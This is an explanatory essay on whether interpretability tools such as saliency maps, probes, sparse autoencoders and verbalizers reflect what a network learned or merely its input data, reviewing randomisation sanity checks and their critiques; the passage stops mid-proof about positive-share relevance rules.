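# Testing whether interpretability tools read the model or merely the data

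## What it means for an explanation to depend on the model

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, whereas ordinary testing only records its outputs. Its tools turn a network's inner workings into something a person can read, such as a picture, an accuracy figure, a list of concepts or a paragraph of English. Engineers and auditors use the results to debug networks, look for bias, and check language models for intentions that their answers do not reveal. These uses assume that the results are about the network, which may not be true. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some widely used tools for image classifiers produce much the same picture when the network's weights are random. Other researchers have since found similar problems in most families of tool.

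### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as turning every negative sum into zero. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

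A network's weights start as random numbers. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers choose this procedure and the arrangement of the layers (the architecture), but not the individual weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn and not what they learn. Whatever a network has learned about cats or French grammar therefore lies in the difference between its initial random weights and its trained weights.

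Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each token into a vector. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Attention modules bring in information from other positions in the text, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform what is already there. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the activation at layer ℓ as a running sum:

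h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector of the input token. It remains a term in the sum at every depth, even in an untrained transformer.

### The tools

A saliency map scores each part of an input, typically each pixel of an image, by its supposed importance to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class, such as "dog", would change if a pixel changed very slightly. The map has the same shape as the input, so a researcher can lay it over the image to see which regions score highest.

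A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activation at some layer. A linear probe computes g(W·h + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the probe's learned parameters, and g turns the result into a prediction. Training the probe does not change the weights of the network under study. High accuracy means that the property is decodable from the activation, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, a property can be decodable without any later layer using it. The probe may also have learned the task itself instead of reading out something the network had already computed. To measure this, researchers train the same probe on a control task with random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. They call the difference selectivity.

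A probe can find only the property somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second network that rebuilds an activation h from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Its encoder turns h into a longer vector z, its decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ, and its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of z to zero, though newer variants enforce sparsity in other ways. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers often interpret latents as concepts. For example, one latent might be active on legal language and another on the names of rivers. Since a dictionary can hold millions of latents, a language model usually writes their descriptions. The auto-interpretability score then measures how well a language model can predict where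 a latent is active from its description alone.

Causal methods start with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes s = a + b and then s + c. An alignment map matches some part of the activations to the variable s. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the part matched to s from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that change the output as the proposed algorithm predicts.

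The newest family of tools, verbalizers, produces text instead of scores. A verbalizer is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. Some verbalizers are ordinary language models that receive the activation in the middle of a suitable prompt, while others are specially trained on activations paired with questions and answers. They are appealing because they might provide privileged information, which is information available from the target model's internals that nobody could get from its input or by questioning it. But a verbalizer may instead recover the input text from the activations, which is called text inversion, and answer from that text alone.

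### Explanations as functions

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write the explanation of a network f at an input x as E(f, x). Here f is the target model, the network that the tool is supposed to explain. E has two arguments, and the explanation can depend on either one. Model-dependence is the degree to which E(f, x) changes when another network replaces f and x stays the same. Measuring it requires a way to compare two explanations, such as a correlation between two saliency maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that the comparison works for any type of explanation that has a suitable similarity measure.

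Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a linear model with two inputs, f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2. Its gradient is (w1, w2), so an explanation that returns the gradient returns the model's weights. An explanation that returns the input x contains no information about f. The table shows both explanations, along with two further rules, for the input x = (2, 5) and two choices of weights.

| Rule for E(f, x) | Weights (3, −1) | Weights (−1, 4) |
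|---|---|---|
| Return the gradient | (3, −1) | (−1, 4) |
| Return the input | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Multiply gradient and input | (6, −5) | (−2, 20) |
| Return the gradient in the wrong order | (−1, 3) | (4, −1) |

It is easier to mistake something like the second row for an explanation when the input is an image than when it is a pair of numbers. An edge detector marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to that of some saliency methods. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the classifier answered "bird" may easily take the outline for the reason.

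The numbers in the third row change with the weights, but part of their pattern comes directly from the input. If x1 were zero, the first number would be zero under any weights.

The changes that matter to an explanation are changes in what the network computes. If an engineer renumbers the units in a hidden layer and moves their weights along with them, the weights are in a different order but the computation is the same, so a good explanation should not change in substance.

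### Where a plausible output comes from

A tool might examine a language model as the model processes a French sentence, and report that a certain activation represents "French text". The report sounds right, but it could have come about in at least four ways.

The first possibility is that the model learned to represent the language of a text, and the tool found that representation. The tool's user wants to know whether this happened.

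The architecture may also have done it before any training. In the running sum above, the vector for each input token is carried into every later layer, so even a transformer with random weights has activations that differ between *maison* and *house*. In image networks, a convolutional layer compares neighbouring pixels whatever its weights are. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which randomly initialised networks, trained on only a single image, could remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. They conclude that an explanation that ignores the learned weights may still hold useful information about the architecture. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise considers it too strict to require that an untrained network's explanation contain no information. It requires only that the explanation depend strongly on f.

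The data alone may also be enough to produce an explanation. For example, a reader can tell that a sentence is in French without examining the network. Much of what people hope to learn from a network, such as the topic of a text, its sentiment, or the outline of an object, is already in the input.

Finally, the tool may have supplied the answer. A probe trained on thousands of labelled sentences can learn which token vectors go with French, and a verbalizer is a language model that could already process French before it was trained on activations. A flexible enough probe can also memorise labels that have nothing to do with the activations. Adebayo and colleagues showed this kind of memorisation in networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which reached more than 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than guessing on new images.

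In practice, these four sources mix. The architecture preserves information from the data, and the tool learns to extract it. Any mix of the four could produce a convincing output, so examining the output more closely does not help determine which of them contributed.

### Why model-dependence is not enough

Users ultimately want explanations to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They argue that human judges can rate only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to rate faithfulness would not need the explanation. Model-dependence is attractive because a researcher can measure it without knowing the model's true reasoning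 process.

An explanation specific enough to be interesting must depend on the model to be faithful to it. If two networks compute their answers differently and a tool gives the same detailed account of both, the account is either wrong about one of them or describes something other than the computation. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) treats model-dependence as a minimal requirement for faithfulness.

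But depending on the model is a very weak requirement. The method in the last row of the table meets it because its output changes whenever the weights change, yet it credits each weight to the wrong input. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its output depends on the model but misdescribes the model's reasoning every time. Users would still make better decisions with it, because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, which accompany the correct answers.

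The problem is not limited to invented systems. Shapley values are a popular way of dividing a model's output among its input features. They are calculated by adding the features to the set of known ones in every possible order and averaging how much each addition shifts the expected output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions. The interventional version breaks the statistical links between known and unknown features. The observational version keeps them, so learning one feature's value also gives information about the others.

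Suppose that w2 = 0 in the linear model, so f ignores x2, and that both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If x1 is already known, learning x2 doesn't change the expected output. If x2 comes first, it shifts the expected output by w1·ρ·x2, because x2 gives information about x1. The average over the two orders is ½·w1·ρ·x2. The observational version therefore gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use, and that credit depends on the model, since it doubles when w1 doubles. Chen and colleagues observed the same thing with health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, yet the observational version gave it importance, while the interventional version gave it none.

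I agree with Chen and colleagues that the observational version is useful for some tasks. In a simulated experiment where 40 out of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, it ranked more of those 40 genes near the top than the interventional version did. The interventional version did far better for loan applicants who wanted to lower the default risk that a particular model assigned them.

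The correct version depends on whether the claim is about the model or about the world that produced the data. Errors arise when someone computes the version suited to one kind of claim and uses it to support the other.

Greater dependence on the model does not mean an explanation is more faithful. Adding random noise to a saliency map makes it look more sensitive to the weights, because two noisy maps resemble each other less than two clean ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) concludes from this that similarity scores can show whether the weights affect an explanation, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass the check. Faithfulness probably does come in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

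### Null models and input-only baselines

To find out which source produced a result, a researcher has to remove one and check whether the result remains. A null model is a comparison system known to lack what the tool claims to find, usually the same architecture with random weights. The researcher applies the tool to this network in the same way, on the same inputs, retraining any probe or autoencoder from scratch. This removes what the target model learned but keeps the architecture, the data and the tool's own capacity to learn. If the tool finds about as much in the random network as in the trained one, its result on the trained network is poor evidence of learning.

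*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience demonstration of the same logic. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain responses using a standard analysis. Random weights are only one kind of null. Other kinds leave more of the trained network intact, so tests using them address narrower questions.

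An input-only baseline gets the same input as the target model but has no access to the model's weights or activations, so it can use only the data and its own knowledge. The baseline might be an edge detector for a saliency map, or, for a verbalizer, a language model that reads the original text and answers the same questions. If the baseline does as well as the tool, the task did not require access to the model's internals, and success at the task cannot show that the tool used them.

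A verbalizer and a text-only baseline can reach the same answer in different ways, so matching answers don't show that the verbalizer ignored the model's activations. To find out whether it used them, a researcher needs cases where the two methods would give different answers, such as two models that read the same text but have learned different things.

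## Saliency maps that look the same when the weights are random

By 2018 researchers had published more than a dozen ways to compute a saliency map, and they often judged these methods by how convincing the maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that does not require knowing which pixels should matter. It compares the trained network's map for an image with the map from a null model, such as the same network with random weights.

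The table lists the main methods they tested. S is the network's score for a class, and a ReLU turns negative sums into zero.

| Method | How it computes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂x for each pixel x | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies of the image | Changed substantially after training on shuffled labels |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Mixed: signs changed, outline stayed |
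| Integrated gradients | Difference from a baseline image (usually black), times the average gradient on the way from the baseline to the image | Mixed: signs changed, outline stayed |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the channels in the last convolutional layer, with weights from the gradient | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back | Failed |
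| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | Failed |

### The two randomisation tests

Weight randomisation has two versions. The cascading version resets layers cumulatively, from the output down. Adebayo and colleagues applied it to Inception v3, a photograph classifier trained on ImageNet. They reset the output layer and computed a new map, then reset the block of layers below it as well and computed another, continuing for 17 steps until no learned weights remained. The independent version resets one layer and leaves the others trained, which helps to locate the layers that a map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues also tested two smaller types of network, a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

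The data randomisation test shuffles the training labels instead of randomising the weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised nearly all of them, then compared its saliency maps with those of a network with the same architecture trained on the true labels. Both networks have fully trained weights, but only the one trained on the true labels has learned what distinguishes a 7 from other digits. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map for a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

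Adebayo and colleagues used several measures to compare maps. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels in each map by score and compares the rankings. They computed it once on the raw scores and once on absolute values, which treat strong evidence against a class like strong evidence for it. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the average, the spread and the shared variation of two maps within small windows. The last measure summarises the directions of the edges in each map as histograms and correlates those. To calibrate the measures, they compared real ImageNet maps with random noise, and every measure averaged within 0.005 of zero. A high score is therefore evidence that two maps are similar, but a method that produced pure noise would still pass the test, because its maps would score near zero.

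### Outlines without learning

The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, applied guided backpropagation to an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and then to the same architecture with random weights. The two maps were almost indistinguishable. Training on shuffled labels did visibly change the guided backpropagation map, but the map still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten zero.

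In the original experiment, the verdict on some saliency methods depended on the measure of similarity. With several blocks of Inception v3 random, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input. Rank correlation on absolute values, SSIM and the histogram measure also stayed high for these two methods, but rank correlation on signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, yet its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed among the highest, close to that of guided backpropagation.

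Convolution explains part of why untrained networks yield outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with one 3 × 3 filter w. The network slides the filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results to get its output f. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂f/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_m a_(i+k, j+m) · w_km, with k and m running over −1, 0 and 1

Here a is 1 where the filter's output is at least zero, and 0 elsewhere. In a region of uniform brightness a has the same value everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but a can change near an edge.

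A single row of pixels shows this. With the filter (2, −3, 2) and the pixels 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, the filter's result is positive everywhere except at the first 5, where it is 2·1 − 3·5 + 2·5 = −3. Ignoring the ends of the row, the gradient is 1, 1, 1, −1, 4, −1, 1, 1. It marks the step from dark to bright and has the same value in both flat areas, even though the filter is untrained. Another random filter would often mark the same place with different numbers, so two maps can look alike to a person and still have a low correlation.

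Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that most resembled the output of an edge detector, and their maps also changed least under randomisation. Still, Adebayo and colleagues describe their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Most of the later dispute is about what conclusions the test can support.

### Signs, black pixels and the input multiplier

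In *A Note about*, a reply to a workshop version of the experiments, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised the earliest objection, which concerned the measurements. They examined integrated gradients on MNIST, where nearly 80% of a typical image is black. With a black baseline, the method gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. Any two maps of the same image therefore share many zeros, which produces a high rank correlation. They showed that even two random vectors correlate at more than 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places and the rest are positive.

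Counting only the non-black pixels lowered the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps from nearly 1 to about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from the formula, which multiplies by the pixel value. Two maps made by multiplying the same image by random vectors correlate at 0.42 on average. When signs were kept, the correlation under the original measure fell to zero.

This objection disputes the premise that the similarity score measures how the method responds to the weights, and for integrated gradients the objection is correct. The published version of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also reports signed correlations and describes the result as a difference between visual and numerical similarity. The objection does not refute the claim that a person looking at the standard picture, which showed absolute values, could not tell the trained network from the random one.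 Sundararajan and Taly agree that the field needs more careful visualisations, and say explicitly that they are not showing the methods to be trustworthy.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, isolated the multiplier's effect by computing integrated gradients with and without it. On Inception, the version without it began to look random from the third randomisation step, and its SSIM was roughly half that of the standard version. On BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, both versions changed as soon as they randomised the first layer, with a median cosine similarity near zero. A word enters BERT as a long vector, so they summed the scores along the vector to get one number per word. Positive and negative scores cancelled in the sum, which removed the trace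 of the input.

They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. Their additional results make me doubt how much of that difference is due to text. Under Spearman correlation, the image maps also fell close to zero after the first step, with or without the multiplier. The contrast appears when image maps are scored with SSIM and text maps with cosine similarity. Their advice to compare maps with and without the multiplier is sound either way, but it does not help with guided backpropagation, which has no multiplier and still failed.

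### Images where the outline is the right answer

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a blank background. A correct saliency map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and an untrained network may also respond most strongly to those pixels because the rest of the image is blank. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps in such a case are no evidence about the saliency method. They add that ImageNet photographs often have the same problem because they show a single centred object, which the label names.

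In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. They therefore propose measuring the effect of training across tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

S(x; M) is now the saliency map for image x and network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test is the special case where t is limited to natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

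Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the correct map should differ from the outline of everything in the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. They also placed ImageNet pictures side by side in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one picture determining the label. A ResNet18 network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for that network. It highlighted both pictures for a network with random weights and for the same network before fine-tuning.

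So guided backpropagation is not strictly independent of the model, and the strongest reading of the 2018 result is wrong. The pairs of networks trained on digits and shapes are particularly good evidence, because both networks work well and receive the same image, and they differ only in what they learned to detect. But the evidence consists mainly of example maps, which show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, not that it usually does. Someone debugging an ordinary classifier on ordinary photographs would still get nearly the same map from an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a debugging tool must depend on the model, but they object that this requirement, tested properly, may be too weak to separate one method from another.

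The result of the randomisation test depends on the network as well as the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised three networks that locate objects in photographs and scored the visible changes in the maps from guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation only 1. They infer that the result depends more on the detector than on the method, and call EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable of the three. I would not go that far, because guided backpropagation works by deleting negative values at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. The method therefore acts like the plain gradient on that network, and its good score there is really the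 plain gradient's.

### What a half-random network still computes

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues report that guided backpropagation did badly when they randomised networks from the top layer down, but did well in an occlusion test, which replaces the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies and measures how far the network's confidence falls. In the occlusion test, on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. LRP passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it into shares at each layer.

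They trace part of the gap to SSIM. One of its factors, for matching patches A and B of two maps, is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero, which counts as a perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave a lot like noise, so some of their good score may have nothing to do with learning.

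They also dispute the premise that randomising the top layers should completely change a faithful map. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part, still trained, and g is the randomised top. If φ does not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations in φ also tend to stay influential. If one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and a neuron above them gets random weights, then by their theorem the probability that the weaker group contributes more to the neuron's positive input is at most about 3%.

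Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, many of its 1,000 class scores stayed close to their old values. The LRP map also hardly changed, which was correct because the output was largely the same.

These arguments undermine using the similarity score as a ranking, and any verdict based on randomising only the top of a network. They do much less to defend guided backpropagation, because the cascade in the original experiment reached the first layer, leaving no trained φ, and the map still looked the same. The occlusion result is only a partial defence. Blurring an object's outline would probably lower the confidence of most object classifiers, even if an edge detector had chosen the regions. Binder and colleagues themselves say that occlusion is an imperfect criterion, since it feeds the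 network unnatural images.

### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. They began by randomising layers from the bottom up, which destroys the features that the top-down order leaves in place. On ImageNet, accuracy dropped to chance as soon as they randomised one layer, whichever end they started from. But every method's maps changed more under the bottom-up order, including those from guided backpropagation, which had hardly changed under the top-down order.

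Their Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") reduces noise by averaging the maps over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing the trained and random networks. Gradient-based methods did worse after averaging, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while guided backpropagation's results barely changed. But the largest SSIM gap between methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

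Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts the scores in each map into 100 bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative rise after full randomisation:

q = [ξ(random) − ξ(trained)] / ξ(trained)

A positive q means the random network's map has a more disordered spread of scores. By this measure, guided backpropagation did better than both the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 ranking.

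The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two tests measure different things. A histogram doesn't record where scores are in the image, so if randomisation moved every highlight but kept the same set of values, q would be zero even though the map had changed completely. Efficient MPRT tests whether maps become less orderly without learning. That is reasonable to expect of a good method, but it is not the same as depending on the model. Hedström and colleagues also included maps of pure random numbers as a control, and even in this easiest case the test did not always rank them last.

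They also scored the reliability of the tests themselves from 0 to 1, based on whether results stayed stable under tiny disturbances and changed under disruptive ones. One of the two new versions scored highest in all 16 settings, though often by less than the statistical uncertainty. No version exceeded 0.74, and the original ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Every saliency method they tried, including guided backpropagation, gave at least somewhat different results when the weights were randomized, so all of them pass if the only question is whether the weights have any effect.

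### How researchers use the test now

The test has become routine. *Unifying VXAI* lists it as a standard measure of fidelity, and researchers have applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders and other tools. Papers that introduce a new saliency method often include it as a short check that is easy to pass. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomises the attention weights of a vision transformer from the top layer down, shows that the maps break down, and concludes that the method is sensitive to the model. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), the rank correlation is low in most conditions, which the paper takes as a sign of high dependence on the model. Yet resetting one layer alone left a correlation of 0.92. The map clearly depends on the network as a whole, but it seems to depend little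 on that layer.

Other recent work uses the test to qualify results. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of networks that detect crop diseases, compares Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on 40 images of apple leaves, randomising from the top down. These are some of the rank correlations with the trained network's map:

| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
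| Next group of blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The study concludes that SmoothGrad "partly fails" and that its good scores for finding diseased spots call for caution. The caution is reasonable, but I think the table supports a milder conclusion. SmoothGrad looks bad only while nearly all of the network is still trained, which is when Binder and colleagues expect faithful maps to keep their structure. When every layer is random, the two methods are fairly close.

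There is no settled choice of similarity measure, and the choice can decide whether a method passes. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) fully randomised small transformers for medical images and compared the maps from the model's built-in explanation. Their cosine similarity stayed at 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure, but the top 10% of image patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was negative. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of what they highlight. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also found that measures disagreed after it randomised the last three layers of VGG-16. For its SplitLRP method, the rank correlation stayed at about 1.00 while SSIM fell to around 0.5. It cites the criticisms by Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic.

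One response is to compare the calculations behind the maps instead of the maps themselves. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) represents the backward calculation behind a map as a probability distribution over paths through the network, and measures the distance between the trained and randomised networks' distributions. This distance distinguishes the two networks even where their maps look similar. That is useful to someone studying the method, but a user who sees only the map still cannot tell which network it came from.

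*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends guided backpropagation and related methods. It accepts that randomising the upper layers barely changes their maps, but argues that the highlighted pixels can still be important, because they correspond to many active neurons and the network's decision shifts significantly. That may make the maps informative about which parts of an image excite a network, but not about what training added, which someone debugging the network needs to know.

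Passing a randomisation test now counts as weaker evidence than it did in 2018. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist for explanations of this kind, calls both randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, and Hedström and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evaluation. A clear failure, where more than one similarity measure shows that the map stays much the same after the whole network is randomised, is still a good reason not to use the map to debug that network on that kind of image.

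## Attribution methods that redraw the input

Randomisation tests show that some saliency maps hardly change when the network's weights do, but they don't show why. For guided backpropagation and several related methods, the cause is the rule that carries the class score back to the pixels, which discards so much of what the network computed that the map is closer to a copy of the image than to an explanation of the decision. Gradient × input and integrated gradients explicitly multiply the image into the result, and are easier to defend.

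### Three ways back through a ReLU

Backpropagation computes a gradient by working backwards from the class score, one layer at a time. Suppose a ReLU unit received the input y on the forward pass and now receives the value R from the layer above, where R is the rate at which the class score rises with the unit's output. The plain gradient passes R on if y was positive and passes on zero otherwise. Deconvolution (DeconvNet), which guided backpropagation builds on, ignores y and passes R on only if R is positive. Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both y and R are positive.

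| y | R | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient column follows from ordinary calculus. An inactive unit can't affect the score, and an active one can raise or lower it. The other two methods delete every negative R, which removes the information that a unit counted against the class.

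The maps look much cleaner as a result, but they lose most of their sensitivity to the class being explained. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave the image classifier VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for the highest-scoring class and for classes picked at random. The gradient's map changed greatly with the class, while the maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same.

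### Why random filters recover the image

To explain this, Nie and colleagues analyse a small network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. They draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance c². Let u be one patch of the image, w_i a filter, and v_i the weight that connects the filter's output at that patch to the chosen class. For this patch, guided backpropagation adds up

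Σ_i max(v_i, 0) · w_i · 1[w_i·u > 0]

The last factor is 1 if the filter is active on the patch and 0 otherwise. When N is large, the sum comes close to its expected value:

N · c/√(2π) · c/√(2π) · u/‖u‖ = (N·c²/2π) · u/‖u‖

Apart from a constant and the patch's length, this is the patch itself. It no longer depends on the class or the individual weights.

The reason can be seen with a patch of two pixels, drawn as an arrow pointing east. Random filters are arrows pointing in every direction, and the active ones are those that point at least slightly east. Their northward and southward parts cancel on average, so their sum points east, like the patch.

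The plain gradient uses v_i in place of max(v_i, 0). Since v_i is negative as often as positive, the average is zero and only noise remains. DeconvNet keeps max(v_i, 0) but drops the last factor, so it averages over filters pointing in every direction and also produces noise. With max-pooling, DeconvNet recovers the image too, though with odd textures. A pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small window, which usually belongs to an active filter, so pooling mostly selects active filters, as the missing factor would.

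The theorem also assumes that all patches have the same length and ignores the borders of the image. If the lengths differed, the sum would still redraw the image, but faint patches would appear as strong as bright ones. The number of filters matters more. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer of 3 × 3 colour filters needs on the order of a thousand filters to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer has to recover the whole image at once, which is much harder. In their experiments, a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture of a 64 × 64 image than a random convolutional network with 64 filters. Depth made little difference. In a random VGG-16, both DeconvNet and guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

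### From random to trained networks

Training makes the filters selective, so the theorem no longer applies directly. Nie and colleagues argue that the map becomes a partial copy of the image. First-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so flat patches activate few of them and drop out of the map. Higher layers remove more of the image.

Their argument for why the class still makes no difference is weaker. They picked two units at random in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, found that the histograms of their weights were similar, and inferred that the two units would send back nearly the same map. This doesn't follow, because two units can have the same weights in different places.

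The experiments are more convincing. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, maps for two randomly chosen classes were much closer together for DeconvNet and guided backpropagation than for the gradient, in both trained and random networks. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient's map changed considerably, but the other two hardly changed. They also built networks whose lower layers were trained and whose upper layers were random. The map from guided backpropagation lost more of the background as they added trained convolutional layers, but training the fully connected layers made almost no difference.

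Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the features that a network has learned to detect, but hardly on how the network turns those features into a class, so it is a poor tool for explaining why a network chose one class over another. That is a narrower failure than the 2018 randomisation experiment suggested. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in *When Explanations Lie* that they confirmed a bug in the code for that experiment, which kept the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers were random. Those published maps are not good evidence that the methods ignore the early layers, and Nie and colleagues' maps show that guided backpropagation does use them.

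### Rules that pass on only positive shares

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in methods that work differently, including common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In LRP, each unit divides its share of the class score among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed, and a contribution is an activation times a weight. The variant called LRP-α1β0 counts only positive contributions. If unit i below has activation a_i and connects to unit j above with weight w_ij, the fraction of j's share that goes to i is

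max(a_i·w_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(a_k·w_kj, 0)

Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation backpropagation also use this rule. The fractions for a whole layer form a matrix Z with no negative entries. The map is Z_1·Z_2·…·Z_n·v, where v selects the class to explain.

Sixt and colleagues prove that such a product approaches rank one as the number of matrices grows, which means that all its columns come to point in the same direction. Take the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), leaving aside the division by the sum:

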